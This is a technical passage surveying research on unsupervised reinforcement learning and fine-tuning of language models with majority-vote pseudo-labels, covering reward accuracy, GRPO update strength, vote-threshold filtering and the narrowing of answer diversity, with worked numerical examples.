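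Shafayat and colleagues also ran SRT directly on test questions, as TTRL does, and compared majority-vote accuracy before and after training. The gains in maj@32 were noticeable but limited, and larger on larger test sets. Much of TTRL's improvement in pass@1 comes from single samples reaching the accuracy that a majority vote could already achieve. But TTRL also improved the majority vote itself, raising maj@64 on MATH-500 by 19 points. This fits the pattern of larger gains on larger test sets, since MATH-500 has 500 problems and AIME 2024 has only 30.

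### Why a wrong label can give mostly correct rewards

On AIME 2024, the majority answer of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B had only 16.6% of the votes on average, and label accuracy was only 37%, but reward accuracy was 92%. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to a "lucky hit". A wrong sample should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever its answer differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. When a model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the pseudo-label and correctly get 0.

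*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) defines the two measures formally: label accuracy is an average over questions, and reward accuracy an average over samples. For a single question, suppose the majority answer has a share f of the samples and the correct answer has a share c. If the majority is correct, every reward is correct. If it is wrong, the samples with the majority answer wrongly get 1, the correct samples wrongly get 0, and all the others rightly get 0. Reward accuracy on that question is therefore

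1 − f − c

Reward accuracy is 12/16, or 75%, if three of 16 samples share a wrong majority answer, one is correct, and the other 12 give scattered wrong answers. On the 7–5–4 question, it is only 4/16, or 25%, because the other 12 samples give either the wrong majority answer or the correct one. Lucky hits therefore keep reward accuracy high on a split vote with many scattered wrong answers, but not on one where a wrong answer narrowly beats the correct one.

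The AIME figures fit this formula. With 63% of the labels wrong and 8% of the rewards wrong, the sum of f and c must have averaged about 13% on the wrongly labelled questions. On multiple-choice questions, a wrong label is much less likely to produce the right reward. If a model that is close to guessing spreads its samples evenly over four options, a wrong majority answer and the correct option together get about half the samples, so only about half the rewards are right.

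*TR-ICRL* (2026) found a similar pattern with a method that gives the model its rewards in the prompt instead of changing its weights. On AIME 2024, label accuracy was 16.56% and reward accuracy was 71.71%. On AIME 2025, they were 20.00% and 73.33%.

### What reward accuracy hides

A reward accuracy of 92% is only slightly higher than a useless reward can achieve. Giving every sample a reward of 0 would teach the model nothing, but it would be about 87% accurate on AIME 2024, because the untrained model was wrong about 87% of the time. Zuo and colleagues observe that a weaker model can have more accurate rewards, and part of the reason is that a reward of 0 is usually correct when nearly every sample is wrong.

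The rewards of 1 matter more because they determine which answer training reinforces. Zuo and colleagues do not report how many of these rewards were correct, but their other figures allow an estimate. Out of 100 samples, about 17 had the majority answer, 13 were correct, and 8 got the wrong reward. These figures are consistent with 11 correct samples and 6 wrong ones getting a reward of 1, and 2 correct samples getting 0. The estimate is only rough because the figure of 13 correct samples comes from a separate evaluation at a lower temperature.

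On this estimate, nearly two thirds of the rewarded samples were correct, even though only 37% of the labels were, because correct majorities had more votes than wrong ones. This probably explains TTRL's success on AIME better than the 92% figure does, since the rewarded samples are the ones that training makes more likely.

In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) separated false positives (wrong samples with a reward of 1) from false negatives (correct samples with a reward of 0) in their own TTRL runs. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, reward accuracy was 94.67% over the first 15 updates and 94.21% over the last 15, so training did not make the rewards more accurate. False positives outnumbered false negatives throughout and made up 82% of the errors at the end.

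False negatives are rarer, but they fall on the samples that are most useful for the model to learn from. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, 18 of 32 samples share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and four give other wrong answers. Only the last four get the right reward, and the update makes the shared wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. Such a case hardly changes the overall reward accuracy when it is averaged with many easy questions. But it can determine what the model learns on that question, because the reward is reliable only while the correct answer has the majority, as *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises.

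Reward accuracy also varies widely between models. Over the course of TTRL training, Shen and colleagues measured these values:

| Model and benchmark | Reward accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 95.53 |
| Qwen3-4B, hardest MATH problems | 87.81 |
| Qwen3-4B, AMC 2023 | 87.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 75.66 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | 74.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC 2023 | 61.48 |
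| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 61.41 |

Qwen3-1.7B's reward accuracy on AIME is far below the 92% that Zuo and colleagues saw at the start of training with a different model. It is also below the accuracy of giving every answer zero reward, which would have been at least 80%, since the model answered 14% correctly before training and 20% after. A likely cause is that training concentrates the samples on one answer, leaving fewer scattered wrong answers that correctly receive zero reward. Zuo and colleagues' run is consistent with this, since they report only that reward accuracy stayed above 75% after starting at 92%. Qwen3-1.7B's answer accuracy still rose by six points, so reward accuracy is a poor guide to whether TTRL will help.

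### How strongly each question drives the update

TTRL keeps every question, but some influence the model more than others. The size of this influence follows from the vote share f. A fraction f of the samples get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the mean reward is also f. Each sample with the majority answer has an advantage of 1 − f, and each other sample has an advantage of −f. Multiplying the advantage of the majority samples by their share gives the total push towards the majority answer:

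f × (1 − f)

The other samples make up a share of 1 − f, so the total push away from their answers is also f(1 − f). Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, give the push for each answer separately. They treat each answer as a single token with its own score, called a logit, which determines its probability. If N of the G samples give a certain answer, the update changes its logit in proportion to

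ω(f) · (N/G) · (1 − f) for the majority answer

−ω(f) · (N/G) · f for any other answer

Here ω(f) is 1 if the algorithm only subtracts the mean reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(f(1 − f)), so ω(f) becomes 1/√(f(1 − f)) and the push towards the majority answer becomes √(f(1 − f)). This is the push in TTRL, which uses GRPO. SRT uses RLOO, which compares each reward with the mean of the other samples' rewards, so its push is f(1 − f) multiplied by a constant factor of 32/31.

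| Vote share f | Push without scaling, f(1 − f) | Push under GRPO, √(f(1 − f)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/16 (all answers differ) | 0.059 | 0.242 |
| 3/16 | 0.152 | 0.390 |
| 7/16 | 0.246 | 0.496 |
| 8/16 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 12/16 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 15/16 | 0.059 | 0.242 |
| 16/16 (unanimous) | 0 | 0 |

The push is zero when the vote is unanimous and largest when the majority answer has exactly half the votes. It is about four times as large for a question with a vote share of 7/16 as for one with 15/16, or about twice as large under GRPO. Reinforcement learning on the majority vote therefore trains hardest on questions with split votes, whereas Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning method gives those questions fewer training examples and a vote threshold removes them.

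On the 7–5–4 question, the unscaled push towards 72 is 0.246. The correct answer, 84, gets a push of −0.137, and each of the four other answers gets −0.027. The correct answer gets the largest negative push because it is the most common of the losing answers. If the nine losing samples had instead given nine different answers, the push towards 72 would have been the same, but each losing answer would have received only −0.027.

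Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general version that does not require single-token answers. For any reward of 0 or 1, if k of G samples get a 1, the GRPO update for that question is exactly

(√(k(G − k)) / G) · (s₊ − s₋)

s₊ is the average direction in which the weights must move to make the rewarded samples more likely, and s₋ is the same for the unrewarded ones. The first factor is the standard deviation of the rewards, which equals √(f(1 − f)) for a majority-vote reward. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, this factor would be squared. The result leaves out GRPO's limit on the size of an update and its penalty for drifting from the reference model. The size of the update also depends on how much s₊ and s₋ differ, so two questions with the same vote share can change the weights by different amounts.

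Bay and Yearick wrote about rewards from a checker that knows the correct answer, so their k is the number of correct samples. When k is zero, the question has no effect. With a majority vote, k is the number of samples that agree with the majority, which is at least one. A question that the model always gets wrong therefore still produces an update towards one of its wrong answers, unless all samples give the same wrong answer. If all 16 answers differ, Zuo and colleagues' published code would reward the first one, with the same push as a 15–1 vote.

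### Strong pushes on unreliable labels

The questions with the strongest push tend to have less reliable labels than those with near-unanimous votes. *RESTRAIN* (2025) counted the votes of a trained Qwen3-4B model on the DAPO problems and found that the majority answer's chance of being correct fell almost linearly as its vote count fell.

If a majority answer with a vote share of f is correct with probability f, the average push towards wrong answers is f(1 − f)², which is largest at a share of one third, or one quarter under GRPO. The average push towards correct answers is f²(1 − f), which is largest at two thirds, or three quarters under GRPO. The push towards wrong answers is the larger of the two when the share is below one half. Real models are not calibrated this neatly, but the calculation explains why questions with moderately strong majorities provide most of the useful training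 and those with moderately weak majorities provide most of the harmful training.

The push measures how much a question contributes to the shared update, not how far the model's answer to that question moves. Each update combines many questions and changes weights that affect all of them. Wilson and colleagues estimated that with 64 to 128 questions per update, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label with a strong push may therefore have little effect on the model's answer to its own question in a single step.

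This protection is probably weaker in small test-time runs. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each makes up a larger part of the training data, and TTRL trains on each one 80 times. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote training to fall behind training on gold labels when it repeats the same questions until errors accumulate.

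## Which problems a vote filter removes

Many wrong labels in majority-vote training come from questions with split votes. An agreement threshold, such as the one-half threshold in Self-Consistency Preference Optimization, removes those questions. But easy questions also tend to have high vote shares, so any rule that selects questions by vote share also changes how hard the training set is. Removing questions with low vote shares tends to make the set easier, while removing those with high vote shares tends to make it harder.

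### One cut-off, two cut-offs or a preference for the middle

A one-sided threshold removes problems with a low vote share. A two-sided filter also removes problems on which all samples agree, because the model has little to gain from them. Other methods favour problems on which about half the samples agree. The table applies a typical version of each rule to four possible vote splits among 16 samples.

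| Rule | All 16 agree | 14 agree | 7–5–4 | All 16 differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided: at least half the votes | Keep | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Two-sided: drop only the two extremes | Drop | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Middle band: 30% to 70% of the votes | Drop | Drop | Keep | Drop |

Shafayat and colleagues applied a one-sided rule to the DAPO collection, where their majority-vote training had peaked and then collapsed. They kept the third of the problems with the highest vote shares, about 5,800 of 17,398. For comparison, they made a second set from the third that the original model solved most often according to the gold labels. Training did not collapse within three passes on either set, and accuracy on new problems reached about the same level as with gold-label training on the whole collection. Vote share was therefore about as useful as the gold labels for finding easy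 problems.

Shafayat and colleagues argue that on hard problems, a model can increase its agreement more easily by abandoning what it knows than by learning to solve them. The experiment supports this only in part. At their usual 16 questions per update, three passes over a third of DAPO take about 1,090 updates, the same as one pass over all of it. Training on the full collection had peaked after 400 to 600 updates, so the easy problems clearly delayed the collapse. But training on the 12,000 MATH problems, which are easier than DAPO, also collapsed after more than two passes, or about 1,500 updates, so a longer run on the easiest third might have ended the same way. The filtered set was also smaller, and they suspect that small sets are more stable. A run on a random third would help separate the effect of size from that of difficulty.

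*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft prepared data for its Phi-4 model by collecting questions from websites and forums and generating several answers to each. Microsoft discarded a question if all the answers agreed, which it took to mean that the question was too easy, or if they were "entirely inconsistent", which it took to mean that the question was too difficult or ambiguous. It then used the most frequent answer in place of the gold label to select generated solutions.

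This filter's stated purpose was to balance difficulty, and it accepts votes far more split than a one-half threshold allows. As described, it would keep the 7–5–4 question and label it with the wrong answer, 72. The questions served as starting points for synthetic text in Phi-4's early training, so another model must have written the answers. The filter therefore selects questions by vote, but it is not an example of a model training on its own majority answers.

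### R-Zero's preference for even splits

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, went further and trained a model to write questions that split the vote. R-Zero starts with two copies of the same model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. If the majority answer has a vote share of f, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2·|f − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, a question earns 1 if half the answers agree, 0.6 if three or seven of the ten agree, and nothing if the vote is unanimous. The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree, and trains the Solver with GRPO on the majority answers. The whole cycle then repeats.

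Huang, Yu and colleagues prefer questions of middling difficulty because they cite theory in which the Solver's potential to learn from a question is at least proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the Solver's chance of answering correctly. This lower bound is highest when p is one half. They drop questions with scattered votes because low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed, or that its label is unreliable.

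The theory requires the Solver's success rate, but R-Zero has only the majority answer's vote share. The two are equal when the majority answer is correct. When it is wrong, a vote share of one half still trains the Solver strongly, but towards a wrong answer. To measure how often this happened, Huang, Yu and colleagues checked 200 questions from each of three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as the truth. Label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. A separate check with Gemini gave lower figures for the same rounds, falling from 71.0% to 48.8%.

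At least part of this decline came from harder questions. The first-round Solver answered 59% of the first-round questions correctly, but only 47% of the third-round questions. Still, the first-round labels were quite good for questions on which at most seven of ten answers agreed. Labels from moderately split votes can therefore be mostly reliable, and a strict threshold would discard many of them.

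The reward can also be as high for an ambiguous question as for a hard one, because a question with two reasonable readings can split the vote evenly. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), a later method in this line, rewards the question writer when several solvers disagree rather than when one solver is uncertain. This makes the reward depend less on one model's tendencies, but an ambiguous question could make several solvers disagree too.

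### Do middling problems repay training?

In *SelectTTRL*, Li, Yue and Gao (2026) tested the preference for medium-difficulty problems in test-time reinforcement learning. They reasoned that easy problems leave little room for improvement and very hard ones tend to get wrong labels. Voting on every problem would have used much of the computation they wanted to save, so they ranked problems by a score that needs only one answer per problem.

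The score, called COS, comes from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Li, Yue and Gao recorded these activations for correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, and averaged the difference between them. COS measures how closely the activations for a new answer align with that average difference. Across four mathematics benchmarks, its rank correlation with the model's accuracy on each question averaged 0.45, so it is only a rough guide to difficulty. Li, Yue and Gao trained on the problems between the 25th and 60th percentiles of COS and tested on the full set. The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over their six benchmarks.

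| Problems used for training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 57.8 | 44.4 |
| Middle band of COS (35%) | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| Problems whose answers the model found least predictable (35%) | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| Random selection (35%) | 55.1 | 41.4 |

Training on the middle band scored higher than training on a random selection, by 1.2 points for one model and 1.5 for the other, but about 1.5 points lower than training on all problems. The paper emphasises a case where selection did better than full training. On AIME 2024 with greedy decoding, Qwen3-8B scored 43.33% with the middle band and 36.67% with all problems, a difference of two problems out of 30. Averaged over 16 samples per problem, full training scored higher, at 40.42% against 38.75%.

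The choice of problems mattered mainly on the small benchmarks. On the three larger ones, training on the middle band scored within about a point of full training, but training on a random selection was rarely much worse. *SelectTTRL* is therefore good evidence that a trainer can skip many problems with little loss in performance. It is weaker evidence that the middle band is the best one to keep, because neither alternative selection was another band of the same ranking, such as the easiest third.

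### A threshold applied to an invented dataset

The following table uses invented numbers to show how a vote threshold changes a mixed dataset of 1,000 problems. The filter keeps a problem only if its most common answer gets at least half the votes.

| Difficulty | Problems before | Wrong labels before | Problems kept | Wrong labels kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 400 | 10 | 380 | 4 |
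| Medium | 350 | 100 | 210 | 36 |
| Hard | 250 | 190 | 50 | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 640 | 64 |

The vote filter raises label accuracy from 70% to 90% and reduces the share of hard problems from 25% to about 8%. It removes 236 wrong labels, but also 124 correct ones. Nearly half the labels on the remaining hard problems are wrong.

In each of the 64 remaining errors, the wrong answer received at least half the votes. Such errors made up about a fifth of the wrong labels before filtering and make up all of them now. A stricter threshold would leave fewer errors, but those would be the ones with the strongest agreement.

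Removing unanimous problems as well would shift the balance back towards hard ones without increasing their number, but it would lower label accuracy. If 290 of the 640 remaining problems were unanimous and six of those had wrong labels, removing them would reduce label accuracy from 90% to about 83%. In reinforcement learning, this second cut-off mostly saves computation, because unanimous problems contribute almost nothing. It matters more in fine-tuning, where they supply the most examples.

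*Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, used reference answers to filter its training data. It removed problems where most samples agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, on the assumption that the reference might be wrong. Without reference answers, a trainer can't make this comparison, and so can't distinguish a wrong answer that most samples agree on from a right one.

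### What a split vote can mean

A threshold treats every low vote share alike, but the same vote can have at least four causes.

| Cause of the split | Worth keeping? | Evidence that could identify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The problem is hard for this model | Yes, if training can avoid reinforcing a wrong answer | A gold label or a stronger model |
| The question is faulty or leaves something out | Only after repair | A careful reading of the question |
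| Several different answers are valid | Yes, with a reward that accepts more than one | A check of each answer against the question |
| The program counted equivalent answers separately | Yes, after merging them | A better comparison rule |

The main loss from a vote filter is hard problems. The model's samples often include the correct answer even when it does not win the vote, so the model may be close to solving the problem. The model also has the most to learn from these problems.

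Faulty questions can also split the vote. Suppose a question asks how many posts a 60-metre fence needs if they stand five metres apart, but doesn't say whether the fence is straight or a closed loop. A straight fence needs 13 posts and a closed loop needs 12, so some samples will give one answer and some the other. Training on the majority answer would teach the model to assume a shape without stating the assumption.

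Comparing answers as text can understate agreement when samples write the same answer in different forms. If seven of 16 samples end in 0.5, five in 1/2 and four in other numbers, the top answer's vote share is 7/16. Counting 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer raises it to 12/16. Merging equivalent answers can also change the winner, because a correct answer split between two forms can otherwise lose to a wrong answer that is always written the same way.

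*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* notes that voting methods depend on good rules for comparing answers. One of Phi-4's developers explained in a Hugging Face discussion of the model that another language model can put final answers into a fixed format before the votes are counted.

Questions with several valid answers are a harder problem, because no comparison rule should merge answers that are really different. In one task from *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model sees the top view of blocks stacked up to three high on a small grid and has to propose a structure that fits. The view does not show the heights, so a problem can have as many as 27 valid answers. A model that spread its samples evenly over all 27 would always be right, but each answer would get less than 4% of the vote, so an agreement threshold would discard the question.

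Ordinary TTRL keeps such a question but rewards only the most frequent answer. After this training, Qwen3-1.7B was right 99.87% of the time on new block problems, but its answers covered an average of only 9.07% of the valid ones. The larger Qwen3-8B had the same coverage, with no variation across five runs. That would happen if each model produced only one valid answer per problem.

Rewarding the two most frequent answers reduced accuracy to 22.10% and coverage to 2.81%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a rare valid answer and a rare mistake can have the same number of votes, so accepting more answers lets in both. On another task, writing logical expressions that fit some observations, accepting the top four answers raised coverage from 31.03% to 39.07% but cut accuracy from 81.79% to 45.54%.

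MS-TTRL therefore uses evidence other than votes to decide which answers are correct. The same model checks each distinct answer eight times, reasoning backwards from the answer to see whether it fits the conditions in the question. An answer that passes at least seven checks counts as correct, and one that passes four or fewer counts as wrong. An answer that passes five or six earns a partial reward, and the model checks it again when the problem comes up again. Among answers counted as correct, rarer ones earn a larger reward.

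On the block task, MS-TTRL raised coverage from 9.07% to 28.39% for Qwen3-1.7B and 57.13% for Qwen3-8B. Both results were slightly better than those of a similar method that used gold labels. Training took about 23% longer than with TTRL. The results depend on the model being able to check a proposed answer against explicit conditions, which is often easier than checking the answer to a long calculation. On a set of number puzzles, such as finding a prime within a given range, coverage was 44.26% with MS-TTRL and 34.39% with TTRL, but the untrained model's coverage was higher than both.

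The vote counts cannot separate the four causes, and neither can answer entropy or the lead over the runner-up, which are computed from the same counts. Asking a model to judge the question directly is unreliable, as the measurements below show.

### How many problems filters remove, and which ones

Even moderate thresholds can remove much of a dataset. In the fine-tuning experiments, thresholds of one half removed nearly three quarters of the training pairs on MATH and about a third of the competition problems. The clearest breakdowns by difficulty come from filters that do not use votes, but they show what can happen when a model's own performance determines which examples remain.

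*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined MetaMathQA, a widely used training set. GPT-3.5 had written solutions to the MATH training problems, and only those that reached the gold answer were kept. The hardest of the five MATH levels has the most problems, yet 51.1% of the problems at that level had no new solution in the filtered set, and the level supplied only 10.5% of all the solutions. This happened because each problem got the same number of attempts, and fewer attempts succeeded on the hard ones. The vote weighting in the 2022 fine-tuning method creates a similar bias against hard problems.

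A vote threshold and a gold-label filter do not remove exactly the same problems. If every sample gives the same wrong answer to a hard problem, a gold-label filter removes the problem, but a vote threshold keeps it with the wrong label. The hard problems that pass a vote threshold therefore include some that the model can solve and some where its samples agree on a wrong answer.

*FLAMES* (2025) measured the bias of a different filter, in which a model judges whether a problem is solvable. The filter rejected 30% of the problems in MATH-500, including 14% of the easiest and 49% of the hardest, which reduced the hardest level's share of the set from 27% to 19%. These are human-written competition problems with known answers, so most of the rejections must have been mistakes. Filtering synthetic problems this way did not improve the models trained on them. *FLAMES* suggests that the filter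 removed too many solvable problems, and the MATH-500 results make that plausible. A model can mistake a hard problem for a faulty one even when it reads the problem rather than just counting votes.

Developers with gold labels often filter even more heavily, to keep problems of a particular difficulty. *Magistral* cut 501,000 mathematics problems to 38,000 by removing those that were too easy or remained unsolved. The final selection used 16 answers per problem from a stronger model already trained with reinforcement learning, so it could keep problems that only a weaker model would have failed to solve.

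*Closing the Data Loop* (2026) kept only problems that Qwen3-8B failed in all four attempts, which left 815,300. It then kept only those that a stronger model could solve, which left 459,600. This second step removed unsolvable and ambiguous problems, along with any that were too hard for the stronger model. A vote among Qwen3-8B's four attempts would have mislabelled every problem in the final set. Problems that developers consider especially valuable when they have gold labels can therefore be useless, or harmful, when the only label is the model's majority answer.

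### Restoring the removed problems

Experiments that put the filtered problems back have had mixed results. In R-Zero, training without the filter lowered average accuracy from 49.07% to 47.35% on mathematics and from 31.15% to 26.69% on general reasoning. Huang, Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to ambiguous and badly posed questions. But they removed both cut-offs at once, so the drop may also have come from very easy questions taking up training time. By contrast, Gkountouras and colleagues found that in self-distillation on competition problems, restoring problems whose top answer had less than half the votes raised accuracy by more than four points.

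The source of the questions may explain part of this difference. R-Zero rewards its Challenger for writing questions that split the vote, so some of the discarded questions were probably faulty. Competition problems are less likely to be faulty. The training method may matter too, because self-distillation does not reward the majority answer directly.

Faulty questions are not always harmful, however. *SPARQ* (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic problems, favoring those with a low solve rate, which a model rarely answered as intended. Labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash indicated that these problems were more likely to have errors, but training on them did not reduce accuracy. Removing the easier problems helped slightly when there was little data and hurt when there was more. *SPARQ* interprets this as a sign that fine-tuning can tolerate a lot of noise. However, its problems came with intended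 answers, and errors in those answers may do less harm than a model's own consistent mistakes.

The strongest evidence for restoring hard problems comes from *DART-Math*, which used gold labels. Tong and colleagues sampled solutions to each problem until they had enough correct ones or reached a limit. One version collected 40 correct solutions per problem, and another collected more for harder problems, up to 192 for the hardest. Both training sets had about 590,000 examples, and both led to better average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks than an ordinary filtered set of the same size. Their 7-billion-parameter model could find a correct solution to more than 90% of MATH-500 problems within about 100 attempts, so most hard problems had been missing only because they were attempted too few times.

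Extra attempts do not have the same benefit without gold labels. With gold labels, one correct solution among 100 attempts is enough to make a useful training example, but in a majority vote the other 99 can outvote it. Putting hard problems back into majority-vote training therefore also brings back their wrong labels, unless the method uses those labels differently, for example by training against weak answers instead of towards the majority.

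A filter can also let problems return if a trainer reapplies its threshold to the same set during training, after the model's answers have come to agree more. Majority-vote training increases agreement on wrong answers as well as correct ones, so some of the returning problems would have the same wrong label as before, now with enough votes to pass. Shafayat and colleagues instead chose their easiest third once, while R-Zero writes new questions in every round and filters them with the current Solver.

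## How voting narrows the range of answers

Each update in majority-vote training makes a question's majority answer more likely, so the next batch of samples usually agrees more than the last. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model's probability shifts towards answers that were already likely. Sharpening raises accuracy when the majority answer is correct, but it also makes every other answer rarer, including any correct answer that lost the vote.

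### The arithmetic of an update

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* derives sharpening from a standard reinforcement learning objective, the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so a larger β penalizes the same change more. If the reward stays fixed, the model that maximizes this objective gives each solution the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

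A majority vote gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0. Solutions that reach the majority answer are therefore multiplied by e^(1/β), and all others by 1. If the majority answer starts with probability p, its probability at the optimum is

p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The winning answer's odds, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of e^(1/β). On the 7–5–4 question, the wrong answer 72 starts with a probability of 0.44. With β = 1, its odds rise from 0.78 to 2.11, and its probability rises to 0.68. The table continues for two more rounds, using each round's optimum as the next round's reference model.

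| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of 72 (wrong majority) | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Probability of 84 (correct) | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Answer entropy | 1.42 | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Chance that 84 appears among 16 samples | over 99% | 96% | 75% | 42% |

The value β = 1 is only for illustration. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, trained models with TTRL at β = 0.001. This makes the factor e^1000, so the optimum gives practically all the probability to the majority answer. Training is still gradual because each gradient step covers only part of the distance to the optimum. If a step covered a tenth of that distance in the example above, the probability of 72 would rise from 0.44 to 0.46.

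If the penalty always used the original model as its reference, the optimum for β = 1 would stay at 0.68. But with the tiny values of β used in practice, a fixed reference model offers little protection.

### Convergence to one answer

The same paper proves that the majority answer's probability converges to 1, assuming that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update raises its probability. More precisely, the proof requires each update to cover at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the optimum.

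Convergence is geometric, meaning that the probability of other answers eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per update. That factor is e^(−1/β), or 0.37 for β = 1, if every update reaches the optimum. If each update covers a tenth of the distance to the optimum, the factor is about 0.94. The theorem predicts that, in the limit, every sample gives the majority answer, but the different solutions that lead to it keep their original proportions.

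To test the theorem, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer stayed the same on all four problems, and its share of the votes rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps.

However, 1,024 samples make a vote much steadier than the eight in the paper's main experiments. A stable majority is also the assumption most likely to fail when the vote is split. On the 7–5–4 question, the correct answer would win about a quarter of fresh 16-sample votes, and each win would push the model towards 84 instead of 72. Hwang and colleagues describe this kind of training as a race between the leading answers, with a random outcome even when the steps are small.

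Training on many questions at once can also violate the assumption, because an update for one question affects the answers to others. Many majority answers changed this way during Zuo and colleagues' TTRL run on MATH-500. The theorem is best read as describing what happens to a question once its majority answer has settled.

GRPO's scaling adds to the pressure on rare answers. When the majority answer has a vote share of f, each sample with that answer gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), and every other sample gets −√(f/(1 − f)). With seven of 16 votes for the majority, these are +1.13 and −0.88. With 15 of 16, they are +0.26 and −3.87, so the one sample with a different answer gets more than four times the penalty of a minority sample in the first case. *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies these growing penalties as a cause of falling entropy. The total magnitude of the advantages across all samples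 still shrinks as the vote nears unanimity.

### Answer entropy and token entropy

The theorem is about final answers, so it directly predicts that answer entropy will fall. Many experiments instead measure token entropy, which often falls at the same time but doesn't have to.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that token entropy fell faster with majority-vote rewards than with gold labels when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on the roughly 17,000 DAPO problems. Zhou and colleagues found that token entropy and solution length dropped sharply early in TTRL training and stayed low, with three training sets and two model sizes.

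Fine-tuning may have a similar effect, though the evidence is indirect. Huang and colleagues tried four sampling temperatures after training PaLM-540B on its own majority answers. Voting was most accurate at 1.2 on both GSM8K and DROP. Before training, they had used 0.7, following earlier work. They believed training had reduced the entropy of the model's output but did not measure it.

Their explanation is plausible because a higher temperature counteracts sharpening. If training had multiplied all the model's token scores by 1.7, sampling at 1.2 would give about the same distribution as sampling at 0.7 did before training. The actual change was surely less uniform, and a comparison of four temperatures cannot give a precise factor. After training, a vote over five samples was more accurate than a vote over 32 had been before. This is consistent with the model's samples agreeing more, but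 better individual solutions would also reduce the number of votes needed.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, measured answer diversity while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base by counting the distinct answers among eight samples per question. The average count fell steadily towards one with majority voting but stayed substantially higher with gold labels. Part of this difference arose because the majority-vote run eventually collapsed, giving the same answer to nearly every question.

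In one of their examples, a model trained by majority vote had to find the sum of two numbers. It solved the equation correctly and worked out that the sum was −5/3, but then gave its final answer as 1. If the model ended every solution this way, its answer entropy would be zero, even if its reasoning still varied with the question. Even near-random text before the fixed answer would earn the full reward, and the token entropy of that text could be very high. High token entropy therefore does not show that the model still considers different answers.

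### Fewer problems solved in 16 attempts

Narrowing should lower pass@k on problems where the correct answer is in the minority. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with TTRL on the MATH training set, MATH-500 or the 30 AIME 2024 problems. They evaluated each model on MATH-500, two years of AIME, AMC and GPQA Diamond. The table shows the average percentage-point change from the untrained model across these five benchmarks.

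| Model | Training problems | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH training set | +3.3 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | +4.7 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | +3.4 | −10.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH training set | +9.5 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | +11.4 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | +7.7 | −10.4 |

Single-sample accuracy rose in 28 of the 30 combinations of model, training set and benchmark, while pass@16 fell in 24. Six of those falls were on GPQA Diamond, where they may partly reflect less guessing, since random guesses among four options would almost always include at least one right answer in 16 attempts. On the four mathematics benchmarks, where lucky guesses are rarer, pass@16 still fell in 18 of 24 cases.

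Training on AIME 2024 caused the largest losses, probably because the model saw the same 30 problems repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues found that, before training, the 4B model solved 10.0% of these problems with one sample (pass@1) and 32.4% with 16 (pass@16). After training, both figures were 16.7%, which is possible only if the model solves each problem either every time or never. In effect, it went from solving about ten problems some of the time to solving five every time.

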